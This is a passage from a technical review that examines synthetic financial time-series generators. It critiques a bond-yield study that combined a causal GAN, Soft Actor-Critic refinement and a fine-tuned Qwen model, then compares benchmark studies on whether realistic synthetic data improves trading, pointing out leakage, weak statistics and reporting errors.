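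Zhang and colleagues also describe futures prices as bounded by the bond's face value and typically between 90 and 110. This description is unreliable for long maturities, since a 30-year bond with a 3% coupon is worth about 122 per 100 of face value at a yield of 2%.

Baldoni, Sparviero and Viola (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Time Series and Curves*, compare three ways of simulating Italian government yields over five years:

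- a block bootstrap of past yield changes, with blocks of random length
- a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each yield from the previous level of all of them and adds resampled errors
- the same method applied to the three Nelson–Siegel factors.

Baldoni and colleagues measure the gap between real and simulated distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For the ten-year yield in monthly data, the divergence was 0.0004 for the bootstrap, 0.116 for the VAR and 0.087 for the Nelson–Siegel version. They acknowledge that this measure favours the bootstrap because it reuses the historical changes.

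The bootstrap produced less convincing whole curves, in which neighbouring maturities sometimes moved irregularly. It also doesn't pull yields towards a long-run level. With uncorrelated monthly changes of 0.2 points, simulated yields would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points after five years and would keep spreading. The other two methods gave smoother curves and allowed yields to return to an average. However, the Nelson–Siegel version leaves out the small deviations of individual maturities from the fitted curve, so an agent looking for slightly mispriced bonds would find none.

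Mohanty's test shows that a generator can fail badly without affecting its usual scores. The model was a normalizing flow, a network with reversible steps that can both generate data and calculate how likely real data are. Mohanty froze two versions and tested them on 60 new trading days from April to July 2026. One version generated a yield change of 34 million standard deviations, yet it gave the real changes a higher average likelihood than the other, stabilised version did, whose largest generated move was 14.7 standard deviations. Resampling the previous 252 daily changes matched the real distribution better than either network, though it had the advantage of more recent data.

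Wang and Ventre complain that papers in this field use incompatible data, horizons and baselines, and the bond generators are an example. One paper measures errors in basis points, another measures squared price errors, and a third measures the divergence between distributions, so nobody can rank the generators from the published scores.

*Creating Disasters* (2023) comes closer to a test of usefulness, although it concerns forecasting instead of trading. It used a GAN to generate one- and ten-year Treasury yields, then trained a network on 100,000 artificial examples to forecast the next day's yields. On real data from 2017 to January 2023, this network beat versions trained on real or mixed data by every measure except the percentage error for the one-year yield. That is a successful TSTR result, but a network can forecast tomorrow's yield accurately by predicting a value close to today's.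 To trade profitably, an agent would need to predict the direction of the change, and the change would have to be large enough to cover trading costs.

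## A study that trained on synthetic bond yields

The researchers who built the bond generators described so far did not test them by trading. In *Predicting Liquidity-Aware Bond Yields using Causal GANs and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Walia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) generated yields for four kinds of bond, trained a language model on a mixture of real and generated yields, and compared its buy, hold and sell signals with what real markets did. They report that signals based on generated data did better than signals based on real data.

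Walia and colleagues released the first version of *Predicting Liquidity-Aware Bond Yields using Causal GANs and Deep Reinforcement Learning* on 24 February 2025 with four authors. A later copy adds a fifth author but has the same method and results. In July 2026 the paper's Hugging Face page linked to no models or datasets and had no comments. Several gaps in the paper's description are hard to fill without code.

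### The data

The data are 120 monthly observations, from between 2013 and 2023, of four yields: ten-year US Treasury notes, corporate bonds rated AAA (the safest grade), corporate bonds rated BAA (the lowest grade above junk) and junk bonds. Walia and colleagues add 12 macroeconomic variables for each month:

- inflation, GDP growth, unemployment and consumer confidence
- the federal funds rate and the money supply
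- the S&P 500 and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility
- oil and gold prices
- the dollar index and the exchange rate between the Indian rupee and the dollar.

None of these variables measures how easily the bonds trade, as trading volume or dealers' spreads would, although the title calls the yields "liquidity-aware". Walia and colleagues also do not say which 12 of the 132 months from 2013 to 2023 they left out.

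### From generated yields to trading signals

The pipeline starts with a GAN that takes random noise and the 12 macroeconomic variables and outputs yields. Walia and colleagues call it a CausalGAN, but the name is misleading. The published formula is an ordinary conditional distribution of yields given the 12 variables, and they cite TimeGAN for the architecture. A causal model would specify which variables affect which, so that a user could change the policy rate and trace the consequences. This generator can learn to associate high inflation with low yields merely because they coincided in the historical data, as they did in 2021.

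A reinforcement learner then adjusts the GAN's output. It uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates the reward that will follow. Training raises the expected sum over time of

r(s, a) + α·H(π(· | s)),

where r is the reward for action a in state s, and H is the entropy of the policy π, a measure of how random its choices are. The weight α is 0.2 in this study. The entropy term keeps the actor from settling on one action too early.

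The study uses reinforcement learning to refine the generated yields, not to trade. Each action adjusts the yields, and the reward measures how realistic the result is, for example by its mean squared error against the real yields. A trading agent's actions would be trades, and its reward would be profit.

Walia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on real and generated yields together. The model takes the month and the four yields as input, without the macroeconomic variables, and outputs a buy, hold or sell signal, an estimate of Value-at-Risk and a volatility forecast. Walia and colleagues do not report how accurate the risk estimates and volatility forecasts were.

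### The reported results

Walia and colleagues measure the mean absolute error, the average distance between the real yield and the model's yield. The first two columns of figures below give their results in percentage points. The last column gives the error of a forecast that next month's yield will equal this month's. It covers July 2020 to December 2022 and is calculated from govinfo's *Bond yields and interest rates, 1952–2022* (2023), which has no junk bond yields.

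| Bond | GAN alone | GAN refined by SAC | No-change forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten-year Treasury | 0.437 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| AAA corporate | 0.343 | 0.124 | 0.19 |
| BAA corporate | 0.372 | 0.174 | 0.20 |
| Junk | 0.594 | 0.458 | – |

The error of 0.103 in the abstract is the lowest of the four. The average for the refined data is 0.21, about half the GAN's 0.44.

A larger language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, rated the trading signals from 1 to 5 by comparing them with actual market outcomes. Three financial experts also rated the outputs, considering the realism of the data and the validity of the signals.

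| Source of the signals | Language-model judge | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refined data | 3.37 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| GAN data | 2.87 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.17 |
| Real data | 2.58 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.67 |

The text gives the GAN's expert average as 3.67, but the individual scores average 4.17, so 3.67 is probably a slip.

Finally, Walia and colleagues counted profitable months. Signals based on the refined data were profitable in 60% of months for AAA bonds and 54% for BAA bonds, more often than signals based on the GAN data or the real data. Results for the other two bonds appear only in a chart.

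### A reward for copying

A reward for closeness encourages the reinforcement learner to reproduce the past. Let x be a generated yield and y the real yield for the same month. If the reward is −(x − y)², the best possible x is y itself. If the learner's inputs describe the economic conditions but don't identify the month, its expected reward is highest when it always generates the average yield for those conditions, just as a flat line has a lower expected squared error than a perfect generator. All scenarios with the same economic conditions would then have the same yield. The entropy term partly counteracts this by adding randomness to the adjustments, but that randomness is a poor substitute for a plausible alternative history.

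A generator that produced new histories would have a large error by this measure. Suppose monthly yield changes are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and a real and a generated series start at the same yield. After a year, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √24, or 0.98 points. The average absolute gap is 0.78 points. An average error of 0.103 points means the refined series stayed close to the path yields actually took.

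Some of this closeness is legitimate, because the GAN receives each month's actual inflation and policy rate, which narrow the range of plausible yields. But 12 variables may be enough to identify almost every month in the record, a problem that also affects the dollar curves of Fukunishi and colleagues. The SAC networks also have ample capacity to memorize the 480 real yields, with 6.3 million parameters, or about 13,000 per yield.

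Walia and colleagues write that their GAN's training objective ensures realistic volatility clustering and autocorrelation. They report no measurements of either, or of fat tails or any other stylised fact, and their evidence that the synthetic data resemble real data is visual. The objective itself guarantees very little, as Quant GAN's weak volatility clustering shows.

Good scores on the stylised facts would not have shown that the synthetic data was useful for training either. An exact copy of the historical record would reproduce all its stylised facts but give an agent nothing new to practise on. A useful evaluation would also need to measure how much the generated series differ from the real one and from each other.

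### Yield errors as price errors

An average error of 0.103 percentage points sounds tiny, but the duration rule makes it look larger. For a bond with a duration of 8, roughly that of a ten-year Treasury note,

price error ≈ 8 × 0.103% = 0.8%.

A bond yielding 3% pays 0.25% interest a month, so the error is more than three times that. The GAN's error of 0.437 points corresponds to 3.5% of the price.

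If Walia and colleagues used the standard Moody's yields, the corporate bond prices are more sensitive to yield errors. According to FRED's *Moody's Seasoned Aaa Corporate Bond Yield (AAA)*, the AAA series covers bonds with maturities of 20 years and above. A 20-year bond that yields 5% and sells at face value has a duration of about 12.5. At that duration, the refined data's yield errors produce price errors of about 1.6% for AAA bonds and 2.2% for BAA bonds.

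The effect on monthly returns depends on how the errors vary over time, which a single average doesn't show. If every generated yield were too high by 0.103 points, the monthly changes would be correct and the returns nearly correct. If the errors were independent from month to month and averaged zero, the average error in the monthly change would be √2 times as large, or 0.146 points, which would change the price of a bond with a duration of 8 by 1.2%.

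It is also unclear what the errors measure. The abstract presents an error of 0.103 as evidence that the generated data replicate the market. But Walia and colleagues say their models tend to overestimate yields, and they partly blame language models' limited ability to predict the future, which suggests that these are forecast errors.

If so, the no-change forecast is the natural comparison. The GAN's errors are then about two and a half times as large as that forecast's for the ten-year Treasury and almost twice as large for the corporate bonds. The refined data would beat the no-change forecast for all three, by about 40% for the Treasury. That would be remarkable, given how little Mohanty's network improved on a no-change forecast. Averaging yields over each month makes their changes slightly predictable, but using this perfectly would reduce the no-change forecast's error by only about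 3%. A more likely explanation is that the reinforcement learner was rewarded for matching the same yields that Walia and colleagues later used to score it.

### Ratings above the real data

Both the judge and the experts rated signals from generated data above signals from real data. If their scores measured realism, even a perfect generator could only have tied with the real data. The experts gave the real data 3.67 out of 5, so they must have been rating something other than realism, at least in part.

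The scores might reflect usefulness, since a language model fine-tuned on more examples, even artificial ones, may give better signals, which is the intended benefit of synthetic data. But smoother data could also lead to clearer and more confident recommendations, which a reader may prefer whether or not they make money. These explanations cannot be separated because a single score combines the realism of the data with the validity of the signals. Walia and colleagues also do not say whether the experts knew which signals came from which data.

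If the judge's monthly scores were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, a 30-month average would have a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.26. The gap of 0.79 between refined and real data would then be about three standard errors, and the gap of 0.29 between GAN and real data only about one. The gap in favor of the refined data may therefore well be more than noise, although the scores are unlikely to be independent because successive ones share most of their two-year lookback.

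### Profitable months

Suppose a trader tosses a coin each month to decide whether to bet on rising or falling yields, with a 50% chance of a profit each time. The probability of at least 18 profitable months in 30, which is 60%, is

[C(30, 18) + C(30, 19) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2³⁰ = 0.18,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k months out of 30. A coin would therefore do at least this well about 18% of the time. It would take 20 profitable months out of 30 to bring the probability below 5%. If the signals really were right 60% of the time, it would take about 150 months, or nearly 13 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the same threshold.

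Walia and colleagues describe the test period both as the last 30 months and as months 85 to 120, which is 36 months. The reported 60% and 54% of profitable months fit the longer period, because 36 monthly yields give 35 monthly changes, and 21 and 19 out of 35 round to those percentages. No number of months out of 30 rounds to 54%. Over 35 months, a coin would still have about a 16% chance of doing at least as well as the AAA result.

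A coin flip is also too easy a benchmark for a period when interest rates rose sharply. The table shows how often a trader who gave a sell signal every month would have been right, counting the signal as correct whenever the yield rose. It covers the four test periods that fit the descriptions if the sample runs from January to December. The yields up to 2022 come from govinfo, and those for 2023 come from Equibles' *Moody's Seasoned Aaa Corporate Bond Yield (AAA)* and *Moody's Seasoned Baa Corporate Bond Yield (BAA)*.

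| Test period | Changes | AAA yield rose | BAA yield rose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2020 to December 2022 | 35 | 20 (57%) | 17 (49%) |
| July 2020 to December 2022 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 16 (53%) |
| January 2021 to December 2023 | 35 | 21 (60%) | 19 (54%) |
| July 2021 to December 2023 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 16 (53%) |

For January 2021 to December 2023, a rule that always sells matches both reported profit rates exactly. Walia and colleagues do not publish their signals, so this may be a coincidence. But the reported rates are no evidence that the language model did better than this rule, which ignores the data.

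Another weakness is that the scoring counts every profitable month as 1 and every losing month as 0, whatever the amounts. From August to December 2023, the BAA yield rose by a total of 0.89 percentage points over three months and fell by 0.99 over the other two. A trader who bet the same amount on rising yields each month would have scored 60% and lost money, even before paying the interest that short sellers owe on borrowed bonds. The score also excludes trading costs, and Walia and colleagues do not explain how they treat a hold signal.

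### Were the test months new to the models?

Walia and colleagues do not mention splitting the data into training and test months. Their formula for the language model's input covers months 1 to 120, as do the data for the generator. Months 85 to 120 were therefore probably in the training data, although the description is too brief to be certain.

The judge's test uses a two-year lookback. This may keep later yields out of the language model's input when it gives a signal, but it does not remove what the model learned about those months during fine-tuning. Excluding the real test months from the fine-tuning data would not be enough either if the reinforcement learner was rewarded for matching all 120 months, because its refined series would carry information about the test period into the language model's training.

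Qwen2.5's training text, even before any fine-tuning, may also have covered this period. Its developers released the model in 2024, so the text probably included news of the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023. A forecast for those years could therefore look good simply because the model was reproducing information from its training.

These problems could also make the comparison between data sources unfair. If the model using real data had less information about the test months than the one using refined data, the refined data would have an advantage unrelated to the quality of the scenarios.

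### What the study establishes

The study shows that the three models can work in sequence and produce readable trading signals from a small monthly dataset. Its clearest numerical result is that refinement by the reinforcement learner, SAC, reduced the mean absolute error for every bond, by 76% for the ten-year Treasury, 64% for AAA, 53% for BAA and 23% for junk. This is good evidence that SAC can move a GAN's output closer to a known series.

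The ratings are also reasonably consistent. All three experts rated the real data lowest, and none rated the GAN data above the refined data. Their preference is worth investigating with the sources concealed and realism and usefulness scored separately.

The study doesn't show whether the generated yields share the stylised facts of real yields, or whether training on them improves trading in months outside the models' training data.

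### A test that could answer the question

A clean version of the experiment could use the same pipeline:

1. Fit the GAN and the reinforcement learner only on months 1 to 84, using month-end yields, and then freeze them. Reward the learner for matching the distribution and dynamics of yields instead of the path they took.
2. Measure the stylised facts of the generated series, and check that they are not near-copies of the training months.
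3. Train identical trading models on real data alone, generated data alone, both together, and a block bootstrap of the real data. Give each model the same amount of training and repeat it from several random starting points.
4. Let every model trade months 85 to 120 with no further training. Calculate each month's return from interest, price changes and trading costs, and compare the results with always holding and always selling.

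The trading model's training data would also have to exclude the test period. A small network trained from scratch would avoid relying on memorized news. Alternatively, researchers could freeze the original language model and test it on the months since the study appeared in February 2025. By the end of November 2026, 21 full months had passed.

Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several generators that differ in realism to find out whether realism predicts performance. An experiment with one generator could show whether its data helped, but not whether more realistic data would have helped more.

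Even this test would have limited power. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of trading performance, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually expressed per year. Over three years, its standard error is roughly 1/√3, or 0.58, so a respectable ratio of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Including bonds from several countries would provide more data, but because their yields often move together, they would add less information than independent bonds would.

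## Whether similarity to real data predicts usefulness

To find out whether more realistic data lead to better trading, a study needs to compare several generators, score the fidelity of each, and test each on real data. Few studies do all three, and the main ones use cryptocurrencies, stock indices or series from outside finance instead of bonds.

### Scores for fidelity and utility

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance generated values would have to move to match the real ones. For two samples of equal size, it is the average gap between their values when both are sorted and paired in order. If the real returns are −2%, 0% and 1% and the generated ones are −1%, 0% and 2%, the distance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67 percentage points.

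Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. Hounwanou and colleagues use a common version,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²),

where x and x′ are real values, y and y′ are generated values, and the researcher chooses σ. The similarity k is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD is zero when the two distributions match.

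To compute a discriminative score, researchers train a classifier to tell real windows from generated ones and subtract 0.5 from its accuracy on new windows. A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0.5 means it is always right.

A stylised-fact gap is the difference between a statistic of the real series and the same statistic of the generated one. For example, *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) uses gaps for the autocorrelation of returns, the autocorrelation of absolute returns, and the leverage effect.

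All of these measure fidelity. The transfer ratio measures utility, by comparing a model trained on generated data with the same model trained on real data. Both face the same real test data, and a ratio of 1 means that the generated data were just as useful. For an error, the ratio is the real-trained model's error divided by the synthetic-trained model's error. For a classifier it is

(AUC_synthetic − 0.5)/(AUC_real − 0.5),

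where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If training on real data gives an AUC of 0.70 and training on generated data gives 0.66, the ratio is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

Similarity to real data is still the usual standard for judging generators. *OpenFinGym* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers 78 finance tasks for AI agents. It grades generated markets by this standard and tests trading separately, so an agent can get a high score for a market that nobody has used to train a trader.

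### Two markets with opposite profits

The argument for training on realistic data assumes that the stylised facts capture the market features that trading decisions depend on, but this assumption does not always hold.

Suppose daily returns have an autocorrelation of +0.05, so that on average 5% of one day's return carries over to the next. A trader buys after every rise and sells short after every fall. If returns are normal with standard deviation σ, the average daily profit is

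0.05 × √(2/π) × σ ≈ 0.04σ,

and the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.04 × √252, or about 0.6. With the fat tails of a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 0.5.

Reversing the sign of every second return leaves the sizes of the returns and their order unchanged, so volatility clustering is identical. The tails are also the same if gains and losses are symmetric. But the autocorrelation becomes −0.05, and the rule loses each day exactly what it used to gain, which gives it a Sharpe ratio of about −0.6. An agent trained on one of these markets would learn a strategy that loses money in the other.

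The difference barely affects the usual scores. The Wasserstein distance and MMD between individual returns are zero, apart from sampling noise. Even the best possible discriminator would correctly classify only about 60% of 24-return windows.

The gap in autocorrelation is the right score for this case, but it is noisy. With 1,000 observations, an unpredictable series has a sample autocorrelation within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time. Both markets will usually fall inside that band and count as reproducing the stylised fact that returns have no autocorrelation. Comparing the two markets directly is more sensitive, but would still detect the difference only about 60% of the time. Volatility clustering widens the band, to ±0.08 in the earlier GARCH example. Detecting an autocorrelation of 0.05 with 80% probability takes over 3,100 independent daily returns, or more than 12 years of data.

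Trading costs limit how much such a small effect matters. The rule reverses its position on about half of all days, so with a daily volatility of 1%, a cost of 0.04% of the value traded would cancel the profit. Monthly bond data allow larger errors, because an autocorrelation of 0.15 lies within the ±0.18 band for a 120-month record. At that autocorrelation, the same rule would earn a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 while trading at most once a month.

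### Forecasts and profits in cryptocurrency markets

Ang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CTBench*, compared eight generators on hourly prices of 452 cryptocurrencies from 2020 to 2024. Their main test has four steps:

1. Fit a generator to 500 days of real returns.
2. Train XGBoost, a forecasting method built from decision trees, on generated returns to predict each coin's next hourly return.
3. Apply the forecaster to the next 30 days of real prices and trade on its predictions.
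4. Move forward 30 days and repeat.

This TSTR test measures profit. One strategy buys the tenth of coins with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest. Another buys only the top fifth, and a third sets each position in proportion to the forecast. The first training window takes 500 days, so the results for 2021 begin in May.

Ang and colleagues present most of the annual results as charts. The table summarises their description.

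| Year | Market | Forecasting | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Rising | Diffusion-TS, a diffusion model, was the most accurate | Diffusion-TS lost money; COSCI-GAN, a GAN, had Sharpe ratios above five in two strategies |
| 2022 | Volatile | Accuracy fell somewhat for all; Diffusion-TS still had the lowest errors | Diffusion-TS had long losing periods; TimeVAE, a VAE, had positive Sharpe ratios in every strategy |
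| 2023 | Sideways | Errors narrowed | COSCI-GAN faltered; TimeVAE and Fourier-Flow, a normalizing flow, had high Sharpe ratios |
| 2024 | Reversing | Accuracy fell again | TimeVAE made a marginal profit; most others were not consistently profitable |

Diffusion-TS, the generator with the best forecasts, was among the worst for trading. Ang and colleagues suggest that it removes the volatility that traders profit from, but they do not test this explanation.

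Part of the result may be due to how forecast error is measured. Suppose returns have a variance of 1 and the best possible forecast has a correlation of 0.05 with them. Its mean squared error is 0.9975, compared with 1 for a forecast that is always zero. A forecast three times too large has an error of 1.0075, which is worse than always forecasting zero. But it ranks the coins in the same order as the best forecast, so it leads to the same trades and the same profit. A generator can therefore do well on forecast error if a forecaster trained on its data predicts values close to zero.

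That explanation is incomplete, because Ang and colleagues also credit Diffusion-TS with preserving the rank order of coins. But rank correlation weights all coins equally, while a strategy's profit may depend on a few that move a lot.

In a separate test, the models reconstruct real returns, and a trading rule takes positions that profit if large deviations between the real and reconstructed returns reverse. The two GANs are excluded because they cannot reconstruct data. KoVAE, another VAE, had the highest growth in 2022 but also large losses during the year. LS4, a hybrid model, had the best growth and Sharpe ratio in 2023. FIDE, another diffusion model, repeatedly had the lowest tail risk but earned nothing or lost money. This test is less relevant to training on synthetic data because it uses no newly generated series. It may also overstate some models' performance, because a model that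 encodes several hours together could use later prices to reconstruct earlier ones.

The main test charges no fees even though it involves trading every hour, which is a serious weakness. The reconstruction test also includes results with a 0.03% fee. At that rate, a strategy that trades a tenth of its portfolio each hour pays about 26% of its value a year in fees. With the fee, KoVAE, which trades frequently, fell several places in the Sharpe ranking, while the ranks of TimeVAE and Diffusion-TS changed less. Fees might change the main test's ranking in the same way.

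The annual results are also noisy. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so only large differences between generators are informative. COSCI-GAN's ratios above five are large enough, but the published formula for one of the two strategies that produced them is flawed. It divides each forecast by the sum of all forecasts, which reverses every position when the sum is negative. With forecasts of +1% and −3%, the weights are −0.5 and +1.5, so the strategy shorts the coin it expects to rise and buys the one it expects to fall.

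CTBench also covers only one asset class, which is very different from bonds, and it measures fidelity by forecast errors and rank correlations rather than by how closely the synthetic data match stylised facts. The study is good evidence that accurate forecasts need not be profitable, but weaker evidence on whether a generator with realistic tails and volatility clustering is better for trading.

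### A test with 83 fidelity metrics

In *MarathonTS*, Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) directly studied how fidelity relates to utility. They used 30 methods to generate long hourly series for nine datasets, with ten random starting points each, and calculated 83 fidelity metrics. They then trained simple models on each generated series for 14 tasks, such as predicting the next day's value or whether it will rise unusually far, and tested the models on real data from later periods.

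Every method had a median transfer ratio below 1 on each of the study's four utility criteria, which are classification and regression, each in two test periods. All 120 results were statistically significant. The best method had a median ratio of 0.95 over the four criteria, and the highest ratio on any single criterion was 0.98. Diffusion-TS had a median ratio of 0.74, and the worst method had 0.39.

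Varshavskiy and colleagues tested whether fidelity predicts utility by ranking the methods by each fidelity metric and by transfer ratio, then correlating the two rankings within each dataset. They call a metric predictive of a utility criterion if this correlation is positive across the datasets after a correction for multiple testing. By this definition, 388 of the 956 metric-criterion pairs (41%) were predictive.

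| Real data used to measure fidelity | Predictive pairs |
|---|---:|
| Training period | 173 of 316 (55%) |
| Validation period, after training | 99 of 316 (31%) |
| Latest period | 116 of 316 (37%) |

The eight remaining pairs involve measures of memorisation, and none was predictive.

The best predictors were metrics of the events the tasks were built on, such as the frequency and duration of large rises, and a comparison of simple features of each window. Their median correlations with the transfer ratio were above 0.8. But no metric of the tails predicted how well the models forecast extreme values.

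Varshavskiy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 methods on different hardware and software. None of the 956 pairs was predictive, whereas the same 16 methods gave 85 predictive pairs in the main run. The drop is partly an effect of the statistical threshold. With nine datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁹, or about 0.004. The correction for multiple testing required at least 75 pairs to reach that value before any could count as predictive, and only 68 did. The association was weak in both runs, with median correlations of 0.21 and 0.20.

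The larger number of predictive pairs in the main run depends heavily on which generators are included. Many of the 30 methods only rearrange windows from the same generator, so they are not independent. If one generator is better than another in every respect, all its variants will score higher on both fidelity and utility, and almost any fidelity metric will appear to predict utility. Leaving out the methods based on the zEDGE generator reduced the number of predictive pairs from 388 to 85. Only 44 pairs remained predictive whichever family of generators was left out.

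The association between similarity and usefulness partly holds for new generators. Varshavskiy and colleagues chose the best metric using all but one family of generators, then used it to compare the excluded family's methods with the others. The metric ordered 75% to 88% of the pairs correctly. In the repeated experiment, this approach worked for three pretrained forecasting models but not for Diffusion-TS.

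One of those forecasting models, TimesFM, shows that a series can be useful without being realistic. Its output was a median forecast, a single smooth path with no random variation. It was generally better for training than series assembled from a VAE's windows, but it was not more realistic. The smoothness also made it useless for some classification tasks, because the series never rose or fell far enough to contain examples of the event. For this reason, 22% of the training runs that used its output failed.

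Real data can also get poor fidelity scores. Varshavskiy and colleagues scored the latest period of each real series as if a generator had produced it. The real data did no better than most of the generators on 20 combinations of metric and reference period, including two with a discriminative score, possibly because the real process had changed over time, as bond markets do between regimes.

The study has two important limitations as evidence about trading. Eight of the nine datasets are not financial and cover subjects such as electricity use, air pollution, traffic and bicycle rentals, most of which have strong daily or weekly cycles. The ninth, Bitcoin, was one of two datasets where even models trained on real data often classified little better than chance, which leaves the transfer ratio undefined.

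Varshavskiy and colleagues also work for zypl.ai, the company that develops zEDGE. Methods based on zEDGE took the top eleven of the 24 places in the ranking, and nobody outside the company can rerun them. However, they disclosed this, fixed the analysis before the main run, and published results that let others recompute the ranking without the company's methods. The conflict of interest matters more for the ranking than for the finding that no synthetic series was as useful as the real one, which also applies to their own methods.

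### Training a generator on the stylised facts

If stylised facts were enough for trading, a generator trained to reproduce them should do especially well. The Stylized Facts Alignment GAN (SFAG), which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Realism*, developed, adds four penalties to the usual GAN objective:

- for fat tails, the gap in the tail index, |ξ_real − ξ_generated|
- for volatility clustering, the average squared gap in the autocorrelation of squared returns
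- for the leverage effect, the gap in the correlation between a day's return and later volatility
- for volatility at different timescales, the gap between two correlation matrices, each of which compares volatility over short and long windows.

None of these penalties concerns the autocorrelation of returns themselves, so a generator could satisfy all of them and still get the sign of that autocorrelation wrong.

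Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained SFAG and two ordinary GANs on about 5,000 daily returns of the Shanghai Composite stock index from 2004 to 2024. Each training example was 2,520 days long, so the data contain fewer than two non-overlapping examples. The table gives the average gaps over five training runs.

| Generator | Tail index | Volatility clustering | Leverage effect | Volatility across timescales |
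|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard GAN | 0.2615 | 0.1431 | 32.4617 | 0.0863 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.0776 | 0.1053 | 33.7440 | 0.1021 |
| SFAG | 0.0146 | 0.0982 | 32.7516 | 0.0436 |

SFAG has the smallest gap in three columns. The leverage figures cannot be right as described, because correlations lie between −1 and 1 and so cannot differ by more than 2. The values of about 32 must measure something else or contain an error. Even as reported, the leverage gap is larger for SFAG than for the standard GAN.

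Zhang, Luo and colleagues then applied a trading rule to the real index and to ten generated series from each model. The rule buys the index if it has risen over the past 60 days and sells it short otherwise. In the table, the 95% threshold is the daily loss that the strategy exceeds on 5% of days.

| Measure | Real data | SFAG | Wasserstein GAN | Standard GAN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.18 | 2.97 | 2.16 | 2.49 |
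| Annual return | 33.10% | 27.80% | 2,152.07% | 2,467.24% |
| Annual volatility | 15.20% | 9.37% | 995.06% | 991.83% |
| Loss at the 95% threshold | 1.10% | 0.91% | 85.79% | 78.03% |
| Average loss beyond the threshold | 2.23% | 0.92% | 144.62% | 141.79% |
| Maximum drawdown | 9.50% | 4.37% | 148.11% | 109.87% |

Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that SFAG behaves realistically in trading while the other GANs collapse. But SFAG's losses barely exceed the threshold. The average loss beyond it is 0.92%, compared with 2.23% for real data and 1.1% for a normal distribution with SFAG's average return and volatility. So the generator with the best tail index produced a strategy with hardly any tail risk. This is possible because the tail index describes the shape of the tail, not its size. The average excess over the threshold is 0.01 percentage points for SFAG and 1.13 for real data, yet both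 tails could have the same index.

The other GANs' results appear to be wrongly scaled. Dividing the Wasserstein GAN's figures by 65.5 gives it the same volatility as the real data. Ignoring a small change in trading costs, its annual return is then 32.9%, its threshold loss 1.31% and its average loss beyond the threshold 2.21%, all close to the real values. Perhaps nobody converted its output back to ordinary daily returns before the backtest. Multiplying every return by 65 would not change any of the four stylised-fact gaps, because they compare quantities that do not depend on scale.

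The Sharpe ratios also look suspiciously high. A ratio of 2.18 over 20 years would be extraordinary for such a simple rule, and the ratio is similar or higher in every generated market. A common programming mistake could explain much of this. If the 60-day return includes the day the rule trades, the rule has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 even when returns are completely unpredictable.

The experiment runs a fixed trading rule on generated prices, which shows whether the rule performs the same on them as on real prices. It doesn't test transfer, because no model was trained on SFAG's data and then used to trade at real prices.

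### The favourable S&P 500 studies

Two studies from December 2025 are more optimistic. *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* (Hounwanou and Gaba, 2025) describes a backtest that repeatedly trains on five years of synthetic data and tests on the following six months of real data. Hounwanou and colleagues instead compared portfolios calculated from real and synthetic data.

| Training data | Sharpe ratio, backtest | Sharpe ratio, portfolio comparison | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | MMD |
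|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real | 0.89 | 0.92 | – | – |
| TimeGAN | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.062 | 0.00184 |
| VAE | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 0.00315 |
| GARCH-type | – | 0.81 | 0.128 | 0.00472 |

In the backtest, TimeGAN's transfer ratio is 0.84/0.89, or 0.94. The most realistic generator also has the highest Sharpe ratio in both studies, as one would expect if realism predicts usefulness. But with only three generators, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

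A bigger problem is that, according to both papers, the data consist of the S&P 500 index alone. Portfolio optimisation divides money between assets, so with only one asset, every generator would produce the same fully invested portfolio and the same Sharpe ratio. But Hounwanou and colleagues report that the portfolios based on real and generated data differ, with a similarity of 0.91 for TimeGAN and 0.73 for the GARCH-type generator. Hounwanou and Gaba list weights for six assets, including 54% in an S&P 500 fund and 7% in Tesla, which went public in 2010, ten years after their sample begins. They don't say where the data for the individual shares came from.

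If the six-asset portfolios are genuine, their similar performance is weak evidence for synthetic data. The weights based on TimeGAN differ from those based on real data by at most two percentage points, and more than half the money is in the index fund either way. Portfolios with such similar holdings would have similar Sharpe ratios, and the test requires no skill at predicting returns.

It is also unclear whether the backtest used data that the generators were not trained on. Hounwanou and Gaba trained the generators on 80% of a record that runs from 2000 to mid-2024, so the training data ends around 2019. Unless they refitted the generators at every step, most of the six-month test periods were in that training data.

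Other details are inconsistent. Hounwanou and Gaba's study reports 200 training rounds for TimeGAN in the text but 100 in the appendix. Hounwanou and colleagues used a slightly shorter record and different settings, yet the two studies report identical Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics for all three generators. GAN training is random enough that this match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The results may come from one set of experiments, in which case the two studies do not confirm each other.

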